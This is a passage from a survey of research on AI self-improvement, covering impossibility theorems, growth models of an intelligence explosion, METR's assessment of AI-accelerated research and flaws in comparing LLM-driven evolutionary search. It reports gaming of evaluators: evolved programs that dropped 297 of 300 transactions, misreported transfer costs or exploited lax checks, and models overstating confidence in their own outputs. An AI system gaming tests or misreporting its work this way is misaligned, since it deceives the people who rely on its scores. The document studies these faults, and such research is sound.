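More samples do not help if the score measures the wrong thing. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no program that always finishes can accept every true improvement and reject every other change. Their proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can refer to its own code. They construct an agent that runs the acceptance program on itself, then does badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also use Kleene's theorem to argue that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

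The problem disappears if each test has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, as in coding benchmarks. But any guarantee then applies only to performance within that time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which the time-limited score rises every round while the true score falls. For example, a coding agent tested for one hour might finish more tasks in that hour by leaving more faults for later.

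The Darwin and Huxley machines have no error budget for the changes they keep. Sengupta's system has one for changes to its scaffold, but Sengupta left it out of the live coding experiments because it took too long, so those results are not evidence for or against it. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee holds when an agent's changes alter the tasks it will face.

### What internal revision cannot add

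Even a system that accepted only true improvements would be limited by the information available to it. Lu's relative-computability theory describes one such limit. In this theory, an agent can query a resource $A$, such as a database. The class $\mathcal C(A)$ contains every yes-or-no problem that some program could always answer correctly using $A$. The agent may rewrite all its code, including its evaluator, its improver and the interpreter that runs it.

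Lu proves that if a process of revision ends with a method that decides some problem, that problem was already in $\mathcal C(A)$. In the proof, a fixed program simulates the chain of revisions by running the original agent, reading the new version that the agent writes, running that version, and continuing until it gets an answer. The fixed program can therefore do everything that the chain can do. Consequently, no amount of revision produces a method for deciding whether an arbitrary program with access to $A$ will ever stop, which is a version of Turing's halting problem.

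The theorem assumes that a computer with access to $A$ can carry out every step, including the choice of which revision to keep. Methods that run on ordinary digital computers satisfy this assumption if $A$ includes every outside source they consult. This holds even when a method trains a model, because the new parameters are still a finite list of numbers. If the agent starts to consult another resource, $E$, the limit becomes what a computer can do with access to both $A$ and $E$. A new source may therefore extend the reach of an agent whose code is unchanged, even when a complete rewrite of that code would not.

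Lu stresses that this does not limit speed or practical skill. $\mathcal C(A)$ includes problems that a program could solve only after $10^{50}$ years. An agent that cut this time to one second would improve enormously without leaving the class. In one of Lu's examples, an agent keeps a growing table of answers it has worked out. The number of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit, although it could always have answered them slowly.

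A bound on the number of questions is more useful in practice. In Lu's experiment with hidden yes-or-no rules, a rule could depend on 12 unknown bits, which allow 4,096 possible rules. Since $q$ yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^q$ rules, no learner is guaranteed to identify the rule with fewer than 12 answers, however it revises itself.

Some information may be available only from a person. If someone privately chooses between two goals, and nothing the agent can observe depends on the choice, the agent cannot reliably discover it by revising itself, but one message from that person would be enough. The limits on closed self-training have a similar cause, so Chen, Wang and Qu treat "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" as different claims.

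*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) has a theorem closer to engineering practice. It shows that an agent's gains diminish if quality has a maximum and the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed. That set can grow even if the model is frozen. For instance, an agent struggling with an unreliable test might write a debugging script that could help it find repairs that were previously out of reach. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on what the scaffold allows the agent to build.

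### Why no search rule wins everywhere

The no-free-lunch theorems state that no search algorithm outperforms another when averaged over all possible problems, provided that the algorithms never test the same candidate twice and learn only each candidate's score. According to *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026), a 1995 report presented this result in response to David Goldberg's claim that evolutionary algorithms do well on a wider range of problems than traditional methods.

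Suppose three programs, A, B and C, each score either 0 or 1, which gives eight possible combinations of scores. A search that can test two programs fails only if both score 0, which happens in two of the eight cases, so every search rule succeeds in six. Choosing the second program based on the first one's score doesn't help, because each remaining program still scores 1 in half of the cases consistent with that score.

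The result changes if the problem has structure. Suppose we know that B never scores lower than A, and C never scores lower than B. Only four cases remain:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a single test, a search that tries C succeeds in three of these cases and a search that tries A succeeds in one, so there is now a best rule.

The theorem depends on giving every assignment of scores equal weight. For large problems, nearly all assignments are as patternless as coin tosses, so past scores give no information about untested candidates. The scores of real programs do have patterns. For example, a program that sorts lists correctly will usually still do so after someone renames a variable. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that the regularity of natural law gives scientific problems a structure that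 some search strategies can exploit. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) adds that the theorem's assumptions can't hold for continuous functions, for which some algorithms perform better on average.

Searches that use language models are even further from the theorem's setting, because a model can read a program and its error messages and has been trained on many similar programs. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) uses this to predict when its method should outperform others. The method uses a language model to search for a program's structure and a separate search to find the best parameter values. It should have an advantage when good structures resemble the model's training data and tuning the parameters makes a real difference. Where tuning mattered little, the method only tied with the alternatives in the experiments.

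*Odds Law* (2026) extends the no-free-lunch result to ways of dividing a problem among several solvers. Averaged over all families of problems, no division is more reliable than the original solvers. Division can still help on the structured problems people face, provided the checkers are informative and the solvers make different mistakes.

The theorems therefore rule out a method that is best for every conceivable problem, but one method could still be best for repairing open-source software or speeding up GPU code. They also don't explain why Gupta and colleagues found no reliably best search procedure, because that result came from experiments on particular tasks and could have turned out differently.

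### Why the theorems do not combine

Adding a statistical acceptance rule to Harris's model would protect good agents from bad edits, but it could also stop the population well short of the best reachable fitness, $f^*$. Harris's population may approach $f^*$ without any program ever reaching it, which requires an endless series of improvements. Wu and colleagues prove that a system with a finite error budget will accept only finitely many changes if there is a limit to how strong the evidence from each test can be.

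The theories also measure different things. Lu's classes don't account for time or resources, so making an agent a million times faster doesn't count as extending its reach, though an acceptance rule could test for exactly that speedup. The no-free-lunch theorems average over all problems, while Harris assumes one fitness function and Wu and colleagues assume one distribution of tasks.

None of these theories shows how to calculate how likely an agent's next edit is to be an improvement. Harris takes the probabilities in the tree as given, and an acceptance rule applies only to changes that have already been proposed. Lu determines only what is possible. The no-free-lunch theorems leave out the knowledge that makes a language model's edits better than random ones.

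Cai and colleagues do include this probability in their theory, under the name of reachability. If each independent proposal has a probability $P$ of being good enough, the chance that at least one of $N$ proposals is good enough is

$$1-(1-P)^N$$

With $P=2\%$ and $N=50$, this is about 64%. The chance of adopting a good change can't be higher, and may be lower because the acceptance rule can reject good proposals. But researchers have to estimate $P$ by experiment for each agent, and $P$ can change after every update. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which an agent's first change is a real improvement but leaves the agent no chance of finding another.

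## Do growth equations predict the path of self-improvement?

Many forecasters set aside the question of whether an agent's next edit will help and model only the overall pace of progress. They represent capability by a single number $I$ and assume that its growth depends on its current level. The simplest such equation is

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=a\,I^{\beta}$$

The constant $a$ sets the speed, and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. When capability rises by 1%, its rate of growth rises by about $\beta$%.

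### Three paths from one equation

If $\beta$ is below 1, capability keeps rising, but its percentage growth slows. If $\beta$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If $\beta$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability becomes infinite at the time

$$T=\frac{I_0^{\,1-\beta}}{a(\beta-1)}$$

where $I_0$ is the starting level. With $a=0.1$, $\beta=1.5$ and a start of 1, this gives $1/(0.1\times0.5)$, or 20 units of time. The first doubling takes 5.9 units, the next 4.1 and the next 2.9. Each takes 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 units.

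| Time | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

At time 2 the three paths are within about 2% of each other, so a small measurement error could hide which one a system is on.

No real system can follow the last column to the end. Erasing one bit takes at least $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature (Landauer's principle), so a one-gigawatt data centre can erase at most about $3.5\times10^{29}$ bits per second. Its memory is also finite, so it can hold only finitely many different programs, and its capability cannot exceed that of the best one. But a ceiling may make little practical difference. In the example, capability passes 1,000 at time 19.4, so a ceiling at that level would affect only the last 0.6 units of time.

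### Adding compute, data, energy and capital

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, let resources grow along with capability. In simplified notation, the total feedback is

$$\beta_{\text{total}}=\beta_0+c\,u_C+d\,u_D+e\,u_E$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the feedback when resources are fixed. The constants $c$, $d$ and $e$ measure how strongly progress responds to compute, data and energy, and each $u$ measures how strongly the corresponding resource grows with capability. Suppose $\beta_0=0.7$, so growth on a fixed stock of chips would slow down. If $c=0.5$ and each 1% gain in capability brings in 0.8% more compute, the total is $0.7+0.5\times0.8=1.1$, which is enough for runaway growth.

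The money for new chips comes from capital $K$, which has its own equation:

$$\frac{dK}{dt}=rK^{\zeta}-\delta K-\chi(I)$$

The three terms are reinvestment, depreciation and the cost of deploying AI. Capital growth can run away by itself only if $\zeta$ is above 1, so that returns rise with scale, and the starting capital is large enough to outgrow the costs.

To rule out an infinity in finite time, Jafari and colleagues look for an upper bound of the form

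$$\frac{dI}{dt}\le\Phi(I)\,\varphi(t)$$

The factor $\varphi(t)$ is the rate at which the hardware can process information, given its power, cooling, memory and bandwidth, and $\Phi(I)$ is how much capability each unit of processing adds. Runaway growth is impossible if $\varphi$ stays bounded and $\Phi(I)$ grows at most linearly with $I$.

A power cap limits how much computing takes place, but the model puts no limit on how much capability each operation can add. With $\varphi$ capped at 0.1 and $\Phi(I)=I^{1.5}$, the bound is the same as in the worked example and allows capability to become infinite at time 20. An operator would also have to show that the feedback stays weak at levels of capability that no system has reached. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the feedback's strength from a company's logs, which gives its present value but doesn't guarantee that it will stay the same.

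The answer also depends on how we measure capability. If $I$ grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Jafari and colleagues propose a scale based on the logarithm of benchmark error relative to the lowest error possible. If those minimum errors are correct, capability on this scale has a maximum, so it can't become infinite.

### Can research labour replace compute?

If AI systems take over research, a lab could soon have far more researchers than its chips can serve with experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with

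$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{\phi}F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $K$ is now research compute, and $L$ is research labour, both human and AI. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas, $\lambda$ accounts for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel, and $\theta$ sets the speed. The function $F$ combines compute and labour into research effort. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one can replace the other. They are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a fixed amount of compute limits research effort however many AI researchers there are.

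Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, so that better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. Take $\phi=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.7$. If compute and labour are substitutes, progress eventually follows the simple growth equation with an exponent of $\phi+\lambda=1.2$, and growth accelerates without limit. If they are complements, research effort hits a ceiling, the exponent is $\phi=0.5$, and the growth rate falls.

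Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They first measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run near the scale of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

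The two versions disagree because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If a unit of computing halves in price but the largest models need ten times as much, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. Wages made up a shrinking share of spending over the period, which suggests that labs were replacing labour with compute if compute was getting cheaper, or that they kept paying for experiments because staff could not take their place if experiments rose in price faster than wages.

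The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no time series for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. An error that was the same everywhere would not affect $\sigma$, but a ratio that changed over the decade would. They warn that the estimate based on experiments "could be badly wrong" for this reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham, Althoff and others, calls the findings inconclusive.

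Labour may also limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency lets the same chips supply more AI labour, but only greater capability can reduce the share of tasks that require people. The model does not cover shortages of compute for training or experiments.

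### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues need to know only the strength of each link in the loop from better algorithms to more capable models and back to better algorithms, not the whole research function. Multiplying these strengths gives the strength of the loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

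They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that the acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, though they think it has been rising.

A loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Suppose training relies on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. Reducing that process's compute to zero would halve the total, but the other process would then block further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". A forecaster who fitted a curve with $\beta$ above 1 during a spurt would wrongly predict an explosion.

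The most direct measurement so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

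On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

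METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

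A doubled rate of progress is not enough to determine $\beta$. The doubling could come from a single boost that AI tools gave researchers before the tools stopped improving, in which case progress would continue at the new rate. It could also happen because each improvement made the next one faster, and then the rate could double again. METR's assessment gives some support to the second explanation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

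Progress can also speed up by less than staff productivity does. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the code is of the same quality and no wordier than before. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, progress also depends on compute, so it need not double. In the middle case of Whitfill and Wu's model, with $\sigma=1$, equal weights for compute and labour, and no waste from parallel work, doubling labour while using the same chips makes progress only 1.41 times as fast.

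### Linear progress or an explosion in 2027

In March 2026, before METR's assessment, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that self-improvement is real but becomes less efficient as it continues. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) lists three assumptions behind an intelligence explosion: the loop is closed, each model brings a larger improvement than the last, and the loop keeps running without added friction. Lambert expects friction to break all three and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

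One source of friction is that automated research is narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on test data, but a lower error does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which Lambert considers a very different skill. More agents working on the same problem also produce more repetition. Lambert cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In the growth equation, such friction would lower $\beta$.

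The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a very different conclusion in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks.

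Progress could be linear, as Lambert expects, and still be fast enough for the 2027 forecast. In one of their simpler methods, Lifland and colleagues extend the recent improvement in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line. Research taste then reaches the superhuman level in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. An exponential projection of how much people working on AI say it helps them gives a later date, mid-2028.

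The main disagreement is whether the measured gains carry over to research as a whole. METR's result is evidence against the idea that friction had already cancelled out AI's help by October. But Lorica points out that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where Lambert also expects rapid gains. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, too, AI can get better and better at improving algorithms without a matching acceleration in broader abilities.

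The forecasters' record is a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their main model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. They then kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, which moved the median date for a superhuman researcher to February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast became slower. Updating this way is legitimate if the model is sound, but such a large surprise may mean that it isn't. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly says that "superintelligence within a year" depends on the acceleration compounding, and calls the extrapolation naive.

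### The method is a black box

Growth equations may describe the pace of progress, but not how a system improves. Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort, and METR's estimate covers all of Anthropic's work at once. If one lab evolved agent code, another ran tree searches and a third used self-play, and capability at each rose from 1 to 4 in ten units of time, $a=0.1$ and $\beta=1.5$ would fit all three. Exponential growth with $a=0.139$ would also fit if we had only the first and last measurements. Neither fit would show which lab had the better method, or what would happen if the labs swapped methods.

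The simple equation also leaves out failures that depend on the method. When $a$ is positive, capability cannot fall, yet R-Zero's accuracy fell in its fourth round. Harris's model can represent a decline because it tracks separate lineages, whereas a growth equation tracks only one number. A forecaster could add a term for decline, but would still need experiments on R-Zero to know when to use it.

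## Why do published comparisons rest on single cases?

Growth equations don't distinguish between methods, so ranking the methods requires experiments. Most researchers have tested their own system under conditions they chose. The table describes these tests for one well-known system from each family.

| Family and system | Benchmark | Base model | Runs | Unit of budget | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
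| Agent code: Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench and Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for the Polyglot tasks | One on SWE-bench, three on Polyglot | Proposals | Its own ablations and agents designed by people |
| Program search: AlphaEvolve | Over 50 maths problems and four engineering problems at Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Best result for each problem | Proposals | Best known results |
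| Self-play: Absolute Zero | Three coding and six maths benchmarks | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B and its coding version | One score for each trained model | Training steps | Its starting models and models trained on curated data |
| Nested agents: Hyperagents | Polyglot, paper review, robotics and maths grading | Frozen commercial models | Five per method | Proposals | Its own ablations, the Darwin machine and existing tools |

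No column is the same in all four rows. Three of the systems count proposals, but a proposal is a program in AlphaEvolve and a whole agent in the Darwin machine and Hyperagents. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on testing a single program. The baselines differ even more. AlphaEvolve had to beat the best published results, while the Darwin machine was compared mainly with versions of itself with a part removed. No common scale relates a gain of 30 points on SWE-bench to a new record in geometry.

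The most closely matched comparison in the table is on Polyglot, where *Hyperagents* copied the Darwin machine's settings, including its 80 proposals. Even there, which method did better depends on whether we compare final scores or gains. The Darwin machine finished four points higher on the full benchmark, but the hyperagents gained more, 18.3 points against 16.5, because they started from a weaker agent.

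The choice of starting model can also change the ranking within a single paper. Zhao and colleagues report that Absolute Zero, when it started from the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, beat the best earlier model of its size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points. But Open-Reasoner-Zero had started from the plain version, and when Absolute Zero did too, it scored 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. Among models that started from the coding version, Absolute Zero led by at least 6 points. Absolute Zero used no curated examples and still came impressively close to Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on 57,000, but these results don't establish that either training method is better.

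### One run or forty

Papers on program search usually report one run of each method, and sometimes up to three. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, a study from September, tested how much this matters. They compared three search procedures: OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, an adaptive variant. All three used GPT-5 mini and the same evaluators on five tasks:

- PRISM is about scheduling requests to language models on a set of servers.
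- Cloudcast is about sending data to many destinations at the lowest transfer cost.
- Transaction scheduling is about finishing a list of transactions as quickly as possible.
- Circle packing is about fitting circles into a square, as in the ShinkaEvolve result.
- The Heilbronn problem is about placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

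For each procedure on each task, they made 40 runs of 200 proposals. They logged every score, so they could calculate what a researcher with fewer runs would have found. Let $M_i(t)$ be the best score in run $i$ after $t$ proposals. Someone who makes $k$ runs and keeps the best result gets

$$\mathcal B_k(t)=\max\big(M_1(t),\dots,M_k(t)\big)$$

The expected best-of-$k$ is the best result among $k$ of the 40 runs, averaged over every way of choosing those $k$ runs. It can't fall as $k$ rises, because adding a run either improves the best result or leaves it unchanged.

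The best score in a set of runs rises faster with the number of runs for some methods than for others. Suppose method A scores 10 in all 40 runs, while method B scores 8 in 36 runs and 15 in the other four. A's best score is 10 however many runs are counted, while B's is probably 8 after one run and reaches 15 by the fortieth.

| Runs ($k$) | Expected best, A | Expected best, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.7 |
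| 3 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 15 |

A user who can do only one run should choose A, and one who can do ten should choose B, so which method is better depends on the number of runs. A paper that compares the best of ten runs of its own method with a single run of a rival is comparing two different quantities. Luck can also distort a comparison of single runs. One run in ten of method B scores 15, and a researcher who got that run would conclude that B was far ahead.

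Oved and colleagues found such a reversal on Cloudcast. The table gives the expected scores, multiplied by 1,000.

| Search procedure | One run | Forty runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |

A follow-up from October, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), found that the top EvoX program on Cloudcast had misreported its transfer cost. Some or all of EvoX's rise to first place may therefore come from a scoring fault.

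The ranking also reverses on the Heilbronn problem, whose evaluator has no known fault. AdaEvolve led EvoX by about 3% with one run and trailed it by less than 1% with 40. Each procedure's 40-run score is the highest from any of its runs, so it depends on a single program, and another 40 runs might produce a different order. The September study gives good reason to distrust rankings from one run, but it doesn't establish which procedure is best with 40.

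The best way to divide a budget also varied. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Giving both the same number of runs of the same length may handicap one of them. This would hardly have mattered on PRISM, where the two procedures' scores differed by less than 0.1%, but nobody could have known that beforehand. Predicting the best division in advance is an open problem.

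### Proposals that cost different amounts

Most studies of program search give each method the same number of proposals. In October, Oved and colleagues used their logs to calculate how many tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, each proposal used. The number ranged from about 16,000 to 39,000 across procedures and tasks, with averages of 23,000 for OpenEvolve, 27,000 for EvoX and 34,000 for AdaEvolve. With equal numbers of proposals, AdaEvolve therefore used about 1.5 times as much computation as OpenEvolve on average, and 1.9 times as much on one task.

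The number of tokens used per proposal varies because the prompt contains the program to be changed and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run. Some procedures also make extra calls to the model to decide what to do next. Independent sampling makes no such calls and its prompt contains only the task, so a sample uses about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, roughly a sixth as many as a proposal. Researchers often justify an evolutionary search by showing that it beats independent sampling with as many samples as the search had proposals, which gives sampling about a sixth of the computation.

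To make a fairer comparison, Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 independent samples for each task and compared the best scores at equal token counts. They also removed programs that exploited faults in the scoring. Each range in the table covers the three search procedures.

| Task | Evolution's lead at equal proposals | Evolution's lead at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
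| Cloudcast | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| PRISM | 0% | 0% |

With equal numbers of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of procedure and task. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that search helps more on this problem because a good program can keep improving through a long series of edits. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt works almost as well as further editing.

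They conclude that the margin used to justify evolutionary search is often "an accounting artifact". Their numbers only partly support this. Measuring by tokens instead of proposals lowered the average lead from 9% to 7%, despite a sixfold difference in token use. The change was small because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The final doubling of the number of samples raised the best score by less than 1.5% on four of the five tasks and by 3.6% on the fifth, Cloudcast. On most tasks, evolution's lead was already small when measured in proposals, once the faulty programs were removed.

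A gain of a few percent can also be large for some problems. On circle packing, EvoX and AdaEvolve beat sampling by 4%, whereas AlphaEvolve's published improvement on the previous record for 26 circles, from 2.6340 to 2.6358, was only 0.07%. A 4% gain would therefore be a good reason to pay for the search when trying to break a record, but it might not matter to someone scheduling transactions.

One of the October comparison's two main limits is that it favored sampling. The 8,000 samples used far fewer tokens than the 40 evolutionary runs, so Oved and colleagues could compare the two only until the samples ran out. This left out about four-fifths of the evolutionary data, although the evolutionary searches were still improving. The reported figures are therefore lower bounds on what evolution gains with a larger budget.

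The other limit is that the main results come from one model, GPT-5 mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 17% to 26% on the Heilbronn problem and by 1% to 7% on circle packing, similar to its leads with GPT-5 mini. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast. Its lead averaged 30% across the three tasks tested with Gemini, compared with about 2% on the same tasks with GPT-5 mini. The value of search therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

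Counting model calls instead of proposals doesn't solve the problem, because later calls have longer prompts. It gave almost the same results as counting proposals. Counting tokens is better, but it still leaves out the cost of running the evaluator and price differences between models.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

The largest lead in the original data had nothing to do with better search. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program scored about five times as high as the best independent sample. Each program had to schedule three lists of 100 transactions, and its score was

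$$\frac{10^6}{1+\text{total time}}$$

The evaluator checked schedules for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones. AdaEvolve's program scheduled only three transactions, one from each list, and dropped the other 297. Its total time was 46, which gave a score of 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 in a total time of 227 and scored 4,386.

Oved and colleagues reran the programs and counted only those that scheduled every transaction. AdaEvolve's score relative to independent sampling fell from 5.06 to 1.02. OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02, because its best program had dropped about 45 transactions. EvoX, which had ranked last with forty runs, stayed at 1.04 and was now slightly ahead of the other two.

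Comparing methods by their best result makes such faults more damaging. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs contained the extreme program, so a single run would probably have missed it, but taking the highest score from all 40 was certain to select it. Evolution also spreads a successful exploit, because high-scoring programs become parents. In the worst run on this task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick.

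Two other evaluators also had faults. On Cloudcast, the evaluator calculated the transfer cost from data that the program itself supplied, so a program could make its plan look cheaper than it was. The PRISM evaluator could accept a server that answered only 2% of its requests, and in 22 of 120 runs the best program failed a direct check of this kind. Oved and colleagues excluded those programs from the comparison. They found no exploits in circle packing or the Heilbronn problem, where the evaluator checks the finished arrangement. This makes evolution's lead on the Heilbronn problem more credible.

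A model's assessment of its own work is no substitute for a better evaluator. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) used language models to search for a hidden word in an online game that ranks every guess by its similarity to the answer. Before seeing each guess's rank, the model estimated the chance that the guess would be in the top 100. In the evolutionary searches, three models overstated this chance by factors of 4.8 to 9.3. One gave an average estimate of 48%, but only 10% of its guesses ranked in the top 100. Selecting the best guesses improved the search but had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the estimates.

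### Cost, incentives and unpublished work

Repeating an experiment is expensive. In the October study, 40 runs of one procedure on one task used an average of 194 million tokens, and all 15 combinations of procedure and task used about 2.9 billion. Agents cost more to test than short programs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 tasks costs $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot, which probably explains why they repeated the Darwin machine's search only on Polyglot. At $22,000 per run, 40 runs on SWE-bench would cost $880,000.

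Self-evolution methods also take people's time, which budgets measured in tokens or proposals leave out. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. If one team spends months on this and another spends a day, the difference in their results may come more from the teams than from their search procedures. What people put into the prompt can have a similar effect.

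Researchers also have an incentive to report wins, because a new method is easier to publish if it beats the old ones. Its inventors know which settings suit it, and they usually choose the tasks. This can bias a comparison even if everyone is honest, although nobody seems to have measured how large the bias is. *CodeEvolve* (2025) took more care than most by running OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with matched settings and budgets. CodeEvolve did better than both on six of nine problems. But its inventors still ran the comparisons, and they had to rely on published results for AlphaEvolve, which is not open source.

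Outsiders know even less about failed attempts inside AI companies. Chen, Wang and Qu note that they can see this work only through what the companies publish, so they can't see part of the most advanced research. If a company publishes one success, readers can't tell how many attempts it took. Chen, Wang and Qu also call rigorous measurement of self-improvement the field's most neglected area. The field's youth probably contributes to this, since 74% of the papers they collected appeared in 2026 and other groups have had little time to repeat the experiments.

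### What one case can prove

Case studies can still be valuable. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method for 4×4 complex matrices is correct, and it was the first improvement on Strassen's method for them in 56 years. This one example is enough to prove that a search guided by a language model can make a new mathematical discovery, regardless of how many runs or tokens it took or why it was published.

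A single success is much weaker evidence of how often a method works. If a method succeeds in only 5% of attempts and its inventors try it on 20 problems, they have a 64% chance of at least one success to publish. Results on a set of problems are more informative. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. This is strong evidence that the matrix result was not a fluke, although the researchers selected the problems themselves.

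To show that AlphaEvolve is better than another method, we would also need to know what the other method would have found with the same model, evaluator and budget. We can't learn this from the best known results, because the people and programs that produced them put very different amounts of effort into each problem. A best known result may have stood because the problem is hard or because few people had tried to improve on it.

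A single case can still refute a general claim. The program that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions proved that the evaluator was faulty, no matter how many other programs the evaluator scored correctly.

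## Which method wins when budgets are equal?

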